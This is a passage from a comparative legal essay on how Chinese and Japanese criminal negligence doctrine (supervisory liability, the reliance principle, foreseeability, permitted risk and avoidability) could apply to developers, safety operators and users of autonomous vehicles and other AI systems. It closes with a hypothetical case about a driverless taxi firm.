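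Huang would require developers to update their software when the technology improves, even if nobody has found a defect. This goes too far for criminal law unless someone defines which improvements matter, since almost all software could be better. But Huang would not blame a developer for a crash after the owner tampered with the software or unlocked a system the developer had disabled. If hackers caused the crash, the developer would be liable only if it had neglected security. If a car's takeover alarm failed while the driver was asleep, the driver's fault would reduce the developer's liability but not remove it.

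Yu Chong (2019), in *刑事合规视野下人工智能的刑法评价进路*, approaches the problem through corporate compliance, treating AI businesses as guarantors against the dangers of their own activities. Yu wants each business to have a programme for assessing the risks in its data and algorithms. Senior executives would be responsible for the programme's goals, middle managers would set up a compliance department and train staff, and outsiders would help to check that the programme worked. After launch, developers would have to correct flawed code, and the businesses deploying a system would have to keep records. A company that carried out an effective programme could receive a lighter penalty or none. If the company was not at fault but a responsible manager had neglected the programme, the manager could be personally liable.

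This resembles the fire plan, the drills and the division of work between president and fire manager, though Yu does not use the Japanese doctrine. The fire cases also suggest a weakness, since the Hotel New Japan had a fire plan, but it was outdated. A court would have to look beyond the compliance documents and examine what people actually did and whether the compliance officer had more power than Taiyo's fire manager.

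Most of these proposals concern physical products. For generative AI, Yuan Bin and Xue Liming (2024), in *生成式人工智能的刑法规制问题研究*, consider providers whose tools criminals use for fraud, such as face-swapping scams. They find that three existing computer and network offences do not fit the provider. One is Article 286-1, which Yu had cited as an encouragement to compliance and which punishes internet service providers for refusing to carry out network-security duties. Yuan and Xue would instead hold providers liable for negligence on the newer theory, without relying on a relationship between supervisor and subordinate, and they want legislation to clarify the basis of that liability.

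The operator gets less attention, partly because Pi assumes that the developer will also run the control room. China's 2021 standard on driving automation includes a dispatcher (调度员), who activates driverless vehicles remotely, and Pi thinks only the developer can do this job. But a taxi company could buy driverless cars and dispatch them itself. Zhou assigns responsibility for passengers on automated public transport mainly to the company that runs it. The taxi company would be responsible, under the test of real authority, for staffing and for when its cars go out, while the developer would be responsible for faults that only it could correct.

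### The reliance principle

The reliance principle (信赖原则), which the Tokushima court used in the first Morinaga trial, means that people do not have to guard against everyone else's misconduct. For example, a driver with the right of way does not have to slow down at every junction in case someone ignores the signs. *Reliance Principle in Japanese Medical Criminal Law* (Lou, 2020) traces the idea to a German traffic case of 1938. Germany's federal court later accepted that surgeons can in principle rely on their colleagues, and the scholar Nishihara Haruo introduced the principle to Japan in the 1960s.

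Japanese scholars generally set three conditions for relying on a medical colleague. The team must have a clear division of labour and suitable equipment, its members must have training and experience, and they must have built real trust through daily work. Lou knows of only one medical case in which a Japanese court accepted reliance as a defence, the electric scalpel case, in which a small child lost a leg below the knee after the scalpel was wrongly connected.

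The courts refused the defence after a mix-up at Yokohama City University Hospital in 1999. A ward nurse handed over two patients without confirming their names, and a surgical nurse sent each to the wrong operating room. Surgeons then operated on the lungs of the heart patient and on the heart of the lung patient, although the men were ten years apart in age and looked different. The courts convicted two nurses, two anaesthetists and two surgeons. The hospital had not clearly assigned the job of checking identity, so each of them had to do it.

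Scholars disagree about whether a supervisor can use reliance on a subordinate as a defence. Nishihara and Yoneda thought a supervisor could, because a subordinate who works well earns some independence. Others hold that someone with a duty to supervise a subordinate cannot rely on them. Lou agrees, since otherwise patients would bear the risk of an intern's mistakes, but would keep the duty to supervise narrow, because a surgeon who had to watch everyone in the room would operate badly. The Sennichi judgment is closer to Nishihara's view, since it allowed the cabaret president to rely on his fire manager until there were warning signs.

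### When a safety operator may trust the machine

Applying the principle to a machine extends it from people, who have duties of their own, to something that has none. Yang Ning (2025), in *人机共驾接管失败时安全员的过失责任*, supports this for safety operators who fail to take over. Yang bases trust between human and machine on the trustworthiness of AI, which Yang describes as having autonomy, agency and an orientation towards human purposes. Using the principle this way extends a model that already governs human organisations, and Yang denies that it would leave anyone with too little responsibility.

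The defence would be an exception. A safety operator who fails to take over has still acted unlawfully in the objective sense. But an operator who reasonably trusted the system to perform its expected functions could not concretely foresee the result and is not to blame for it. Yang judges whether the trust was reasonable by looking at the safety operator, the driving system and the interaction between them, at each level of automation.

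At Level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4 the car can deal with emergencies itself within a limited area, and at Level 5 it can do so everywhere. Pi would not allow the defence at Level 3, because the law requires a person in the seat precisely because the car cannot yet control its own dangers. Someone whose job is to catch the car's mistakes can hardly plead that they trusted it to drive safely. The principle also developed around other road users, who must obey traffic law. China's 2018 rules for road tests required the test driver to watch the vehicle and its surroundings at all times.

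Yang's argument is stronger where the rules let the person look away until the system alerts them. Labour is then divided between the person and the system, and the system's test record might partly justify relying on it, as daily acquaintance does in a hospital team. In the Tempe crash, a driver entitled to wait for the alarm would have had 0.2 seconds to react, so she could be at fault only if she had a duty to keep watching. Pi also wants to protect people from impossible demands, though not through the reliance principle. He compares taking over at Level 3 to seizing the reins from a coachman who is about to faint, and would not convict someone who took over but could not prevent the crash. He objects to the takeover duty itself because it shifts the developer's responsibility onto the person in the seat.

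### The ordinary user

Zhou would make users responsible at every level of automation. He argues that cars are tools and people must watch the tools they use, just as a dog's owner may not sleep while the dog is outside biting people. He criticises Pi's position as too absolute. In his view, if a child runs into the road and a Level 5 car shows no sign of braking, a user who notices must stop it, and one who deliberately lets it continue may be guilty of intentional killing. Zhou recognises that this could penalise attentive users while sparing those who never look, so he wants a law requiring all users, even those who cannot drive, to monitor the car closely.

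That would defeat much of the purpose of a car for people who cannot drive, and it gives the duty to the person with the least control over the software. Liu Xianquan (2021), in *人工知能時代における刑事責任の変遷*, would clear a passenger who does not interfere with the car and would give designers a higher, professional duty of care. He thinks that if a statute required designers to ensure their cars obeyed traffic rules, a designer could be guilty of negligence when a car broke them and crashed. Zhou replies that makers foresee only a probability of accidents, not a particular collision. Zhou's case is stronger for things that users control. Someone who ignores a necessary software update, or drives on snow without chains, may be at fault even if the crash was by then unavoidable.

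### What prosecutors have charged so far

No Chinese court appears to have convicted an AI developer of supervisory or managerial negligence, and Pi, Huang, Yu and Zhou cite no such conviction. In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted two people behind Alien Chat, a companion chatbot app, of producing obscene material for profit (制作淫秽物品牟利罪). That offence requires intent, so the prosecution had to prove more than a failure to control the chatbot. The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court heard the appeal in January 2026.

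## What a developer must foresee and be able to prevent

A developer's liability depends largely on how generally a court may describe the danger that the developer had to foresee, and then on whether the developer could have prevented the harm. Hotel fires were a familiar danger with well-known remedies before the Hotel New Japan burned, but a learning system may fail in a way that its developer never tested for and cannot fully explain afterwards. Prosecutors would hardly ever win if the law required the developer to have foreseen that particular failure, but if it were enough to know that complicated software sometimes goes wrong, anyone who released it would risk prison.

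### The fire in the Ikoma Tunnel

In December 2000, the Supreme Court of Japan (最高裁判所) considered a fire in the Ikoma railway tunnel that had started through an obscure mechanism. A qualified worker had been joining power cables there. A cable at very high voltage induces a stray current, which copper plates should lead into the ground. The job called for plates of two sizes, and he left one size off a connector. The current flowed into a part of the connector that was not meant to carry it, formed a carbonised path there, and kept flowing for a long time until the fire started.

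The Court was willing to assume that he could not have foreseen the carbonised path. It was enough that he could have foreseen that the current might cause a fire if it flowed for a long time through the wrong part. He did not need to be able to predict the exact physical process, only that his mistake might lead to a fire. Anyone qualified to fit an earthing plate knows roughly what may happen if it is left out.

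Hihara (日原, 2022), in *AIの利活用における刑法上の諸問題（2）*, applies this reasoning to AI. In 2018 a driver fell asleep on the Tomei expressway while using a driver-assistance system that relied on a person to watch the road. The car accelerated into a stopped motorcycle, killing one person and injuring two. The Yokohama District Court held that the driver could have foreseen an accident because the driver understood that the system might not always respond properly. Under the Ikoma reasoning, it did not matter that the driver did not know why the system had failed to detect the motorcycle.

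Hihara argues that makers cannot use unpredictability as a defence, because it is the reason they owe a duty of care. He borrows the example of a zoo manager who lets a tiger out and then protests that nobody can control a tiger. The comparison works for a system that its maker knows is dangerous, but whether a carefully tested car is dangerous in the same way is the point in dispute.

### When general foresight is too little

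*東電原発事故刑事上告審決定* (Maeda [前田], 2025) discusses two later Japanese cases that set a limit. In April 2005, a JR West train took a curve too fast and derailed, killing 106 people. The lawyers prosecuting the company's leaders argued that it was enough for the leaders to know that a train would derail if its driver went far over the speed limit. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2017. No regulation had required automatic braking equipment on curves, most railways had not installed it there, and nobody at JR West had thought this curve more dangerous than others.

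This is hard to reconcile with the hotel cases, where it was enough to foresee what would happen once a fire broke out. The precautions seem to explain the difference. The law already required sprinklers at the Hotel New Japan, and inspectors kept asking for them. JR West's managers would have had to pick out one curve among many, using a method that no other Japanese railway used.

In March 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives of the power company TEPCO over the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. In 2008 the company had calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, where the ground level was 10 metres. But the calculation relied on a 2002 government assessment. The body that produced the assessment had given it a low reliability rating, and the authorities had not fully adopted it. The Court accepted that this information did not show a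 "realistic possibility" of such a wave.

The High Court had explained that the degree of foreseeability required depends on the precaution that the prosecution says was missing, which here was shutting down the plant until its defences were ready. Because that is a drastic step for a company with a legal duty to supply electricity, the prosecution needed to prove a fairly high degree of foreseeability. Justice Kusano added that the executives' failure to report the 2008 calculation promptly to the government might have supported a charge, but the prosecution had not brought one on that basis.

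This suggests that an AI developer must do more as the evidence of danger gets stronger, though the Supreme Court did not say so explicitly. Weak evidence may be enough to require a report or an investigation, but a duty to withdraw a product would require much stronger evidence.

### The opaque algorithm

In *自动驾驶汽车交通肇事的刑法归责*, Wei Chao (2024) argues that an opaque algorithm does not excuse a manufacturer that has breached its duty of care. Wei first denies that the algorithm is opaque to the manufacturer, because experts can analyse the code and techniques for explaining AI decisions have improved. This is too optimistic, because an image-recognition network consists largely of numbers set during training, and an engineer cannot tell from reading them why the car classified a pedestrian as sky.

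The next argument does not need that premise. It is that a manufacturer should not put a car on the road if it cannot explain how the car will behave, so its ignorance is itself a breach. Wei bases this duty to explain partly on a 2021 code of AI ethics and a 2022 regulation on recommendation services, neither of which is an obvious basis for holding a car engineer criminally liable.

Wei also thinks the manufacturer need not foresee which act of the car will cause harm, because even an intentional offender only has to grasp the basic course of events, and a negligent one cannot be required to foresee more. This agrees with the Ikoma decision. But Wei thinks foreseeability follows almost automatically once the manufacturer has created an unlawful risk. The Japanese courts treat foreseeability as a separate question, and they acquitted JR West's managers on that question.

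Lin Yujia (2024), in *自动驾驶事故中的过失犯罪分析*, also rejects opacity as an excuse, but starts from a different theory. Chinese law treats negligence as a state of mind alongside intent, so Lin thinks the newer theory, which looks for substandard conduct, does not fit the Criminal Law. The law recognises two forms of negligence. An overconfident person foresees the harm but fails to prevent it, and a careless person fails to foresee harm that was foreseeable. For Lin, a developer is careless if it fails to foresee dangers to traffic that the science and technology of the time would have revealed. Because this test is objective, Lin and Wei would often agree. They might disagree about a firm that met every standard but knew of a danger the standards did not cover, since Lin's theory gives more weight to what the firm knew.

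Chu Chencheng (2018), in *人工智能时代刑法归责的走向*, is more worried about convicting too many people. Chu discusses a German example in which a navigation device tells a driver in thick fog to turn right, and the car goes into the Rhine. The maker of an ordinary device could have foreseen a wrong instruction in fog and programmed against it. If the device had learned and adapted beyond human control, there might be no one to hold responsible. Some German scholars would close this gap by making robots criminally responsible, and others by adapting the existing law. Chu fears that adapting the law would stretch negligence too far, and wants to keep it narrow so that criminal law remains a last resort and technology can develop. Wei replies that every industry could say that punishment discourages it, which answers the argument about innovation but not Chu's concern about stretching negligence.

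Zhou Guangquan (2026), in *人工智能时代的过失犯论*, would require a low degree of foresight of danger, less definite than concrete foresight but more definite than the vague fear that satisfies the sense-of-unease theory. The developer must gather information about risks and use it to prepare a reasonable and systematic plan for removing them with the technology available at the time. Permitted risk and the reliance principle would limit liability.

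Zhou's proposal seems the most workable of the four because under it a developer can tell what to do before anyone knows exactly what will go wrong. But "low degree" is vague, and a prosecutor could stretch it. Under the TEPCO reasoning, the prosecutor would have to name the missing precaution and show that what the developer knew, or should have found out, justified it. A low degree of foresight could then be enough to require further tests, but not to require shutting down a service.

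### How much risk the law permits

Permitted risk is danger that the law accepts because an activity is useful and the people responsible have taken reasonable precautions. Wei argues that a driverless car does not qualify merely because it is safer than a human driver, since a court cannot tell from a low accident rate whether the manufacturer was careless in a particular crash.

Matsumiya (2021), in *自動運転をめぐる刑事法的諸問題*, doubts that fewer deaths are enough even to justify allowing driverless cars. In 2020, 2,839 people died on Japan's roads, mostly through the fault of a driver who could have avoided the death. If driverless cars reduced the number to 2,000, nobody might be to blame for those deaths, and society would have to accept them as fate. Matsumiya therefore thinks the number of deaths permitted with driverless cars must be far lower, perhaps close to the number of road deaths that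 are nobody's fault today, which in Japan is almost zero. He is probably right about how people would react, but having somebody to blame is a weak reason to keep the cars off the road when more than 800 additional people would die each year as a result.

Technical standards offer a more concrete limit. Wei distinguishes manufacturing defects, such as a sensor that fails despite all possible care, from design defects that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided. A manufacturer that proves it met the binding production standards is not liable for a manufacturing defect. Wei extends this protection to crashes that nobody can explain, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that selling a car whose behavior cannot be explained is itself a breach. Making the manufacturer prove compliance is also odd, since in a criminal trial the prosecution should have to prove the breach.

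Wei reports that Chu and others have argued for restraint in applying criminal law while the industry has no clear standards. Wei answers that a 2021 Chinese guide lists 72 standards projects for connected vehicles. That number does little to answer the objection unless one of the projects covers the failure in question.

Hihara describes a Japanese standard for personal care robots, JIS B 8445, that covers wrong decisions by a machine. A robot that brings coffee instead of water poses an acceptable risk, but one that brings a drink in a broken cup does not. The maker can reduce the risk by making decisions more reliable, for instance with better sensors, or by limiting the robot's use so that a wrong decision does less harm. A developer can limit the system's use without knowing why it makes mistakes.

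Hihara treats such standards as a minimum and expects makers to do more when technology has outpaced the standards. He also warns that courts could expand negligence without limit if they punished breaches of duties that no law sets out, so he wants legislation or at least official guidelines.

Others would apply permitted risk earlier. *容许风险与自动驾驶场景中的注意义务* (2024) uses it to divide the management of risk fairly among developers, manufacturers, sellers and users, and derives each party's duty of care from its share. Chu, in an article on programming cars for unavoidable crashes, would exempt a programmer from liability if the technology brings an overall benefit and the programmer has met a statutory duty of best effort. Both approaches depend on someone writing the rules first, which is difficult while the technology keeps changing.

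### Would the fix have worked?

Yang Xufeng (2023), in *过失犯的结果回避可能性*, divides avoidability into two questions. The first is whether, viewed from before the accident, the precaution was necessary and the defendant could have taken it. The second is whether, viewed afterwards, it would have worked. Even a careless defendant can escape liability on the second question. In a 2003 Japanese case that Hihara describes, a driver entered a junction on a flashing yellow light without slowing down properly. Another car came through a flashing red at about 70 km/h, and its driver had been drinking and was reaching for a dropped phone. The Supreme Court thought the defendant might not have stopped in time even at 10 to 15 km/h, which left a reasonable doubt about whether slowing down would have prevented the accident.

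In 1989, Japan's Supreme Court accepted that an omission causes a result if acting would have prevented it in eight or nine cases out of ten. A failure to update software may not meet this standard. Suppose an update would have halved the number of pedestrians a car failed to detect. It would have saved lives over a year, but a criminal court must decide whether it would have saved a particular victim, and the chance of that is only about even.

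Simpler precautions are easier to assess, because an expert can estimate what braking would have done much more easily than what a retrained network would have detected. Wei cites research that found detection systems 5 per cent less accurate for people with darker skin, and thinks cars with this bias should in principle stay off the road. If they are allowed, an extra program could slow the car and sound the horn whenever the system was unsure, then stop the car if the doubt remained. Taking the cars off the road would certainly have prevented the crash, but it is expensive, and on the TEPCO reasoning an expensive precaution needs stronger evidence of danger, so it may be the hardest precaution to prove necessary.

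A repair made after an accident does not by itself show that the developer could have foreseen or prevented it. Wei infers that Tesla could have prevented the 2016 Florida crash because it improved its software quickly afterwards. The improvement suggests that the technology existed, but not that anyone had reason to look for the fault beforehand, or that the new software would have stopped that car. *论智能辅助场景下交通事故的刑事责任* argues that a court should use hindsight to find the defect, but judge foreseeability by the technology available before the crash.

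Sometimes nobody can establish exactly what caused the harm. In 1990 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the convictions of company directors over a leather spray that had made users seriously ill, although no one had identified the harmful substance. The court accepted that the spray was to blame because it could rule out other causes. Hihara points out that judges can rule out only the causes they know about, so this method may deprive the defendant of the benefit of the doubt. He wants makers to work towards explainable systems, which could help establish what caused an accident.

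The problem grows when several firms supply the sensors, maps, software and vehicle. Hihara proposes that the court establish what each person contributed and whether that is enough to attribute the harm to them. He sees a similar difficulty with company boards, where each director can say that the others would have voted down a recall anyway, an excuse the German court did not accept. The article on driver assistance would narrow the liability of AI providers and carmakers when they and the driver are all negligent, by applying the thresholds of the Chinese traffic offence.

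Matsumiya would put finding the cause ahead of punishment. People who may face prosecution have a right to silence, so the state cannot force them to tell investigators everything. He therefore wants accident investigations kept separate from criminal cases, with insurance to compensate victims. This seems sensible for an unfamiliar failure, because explaining it matters more for protecting future passengers than for deciding a court case.

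### A hypothetical taxi firm

A hypothetical firm runs driverless taxis on software it wrote itself. Over four months, its staff file thirty reports that the cars fail to detect people crouching beside the road at dusk. The head of safety reads the reports and has the power to suspend evening trips, but she lets them continue because a new version of the software is due soon. One evening, a taxi kills a man changing a tyre.

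She faces a serious risk of criminal liability because she had both the information and real authority over the precaution. Hihara finds the same combination in Japanese product cases, including the conviction of the president of Paloma, whose gas water heaters became dangerous after contractors tampered with their wiring. Matsumiya would also hold a carmaker or programmer liable for failing to act after a substantial number of accident reports. No one needs to know why the software misses crouching people, because the reports describe the danger specifically enough even for a court that requires concrete foreseeability. In Lin's terms, she was overconfident if she foresaw a collision and trusted that the update would come in time.

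A safety certificate would not help her much, because the reports showed a danger that the tests had missed. To show that the harm was avoidable, the prosecutor should argue that suspending evening trips would have kept this taxi off the road, rather than rely on the unfinished update, which might not have worked. Thirty reports of the same fault are strong enough evidence to justify a suspension.

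Now suppose there had been no reports. The firm has tested widely, met the standards and followed the research. Low sun reflects off a lorry in an unusual way, the software mistakes a cyclist for part of the reflection, and the taxi kills the cyclist. The head of safety has the same authority as before, and she knew in a general way that driverless cars sometimes make mistakes. But similarly general knowledge, that a train going much too fast would derail, was not enough to convict JR West's managers. Unlike the worker at Ikoma, she had not left out a known safeguard. A court would probably acquit her, and on Wei's view the firm's compliance with the standards would count as permitted risk even if nobody could explain the error.

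That could change if the software had registered low confidence in its reading of the scene and the firm had never decided what a taxi should do in that situation. Zhou Guangquan could then argue that the firm had failed to plan for a risk it could have identified without knowing about the reflection. The prosecutor would still have to prove that slowing down at that moment would have saved the cyclist. Without that proof, the head of safety would not be convicted, although the accident has now given her a first report of the fault.
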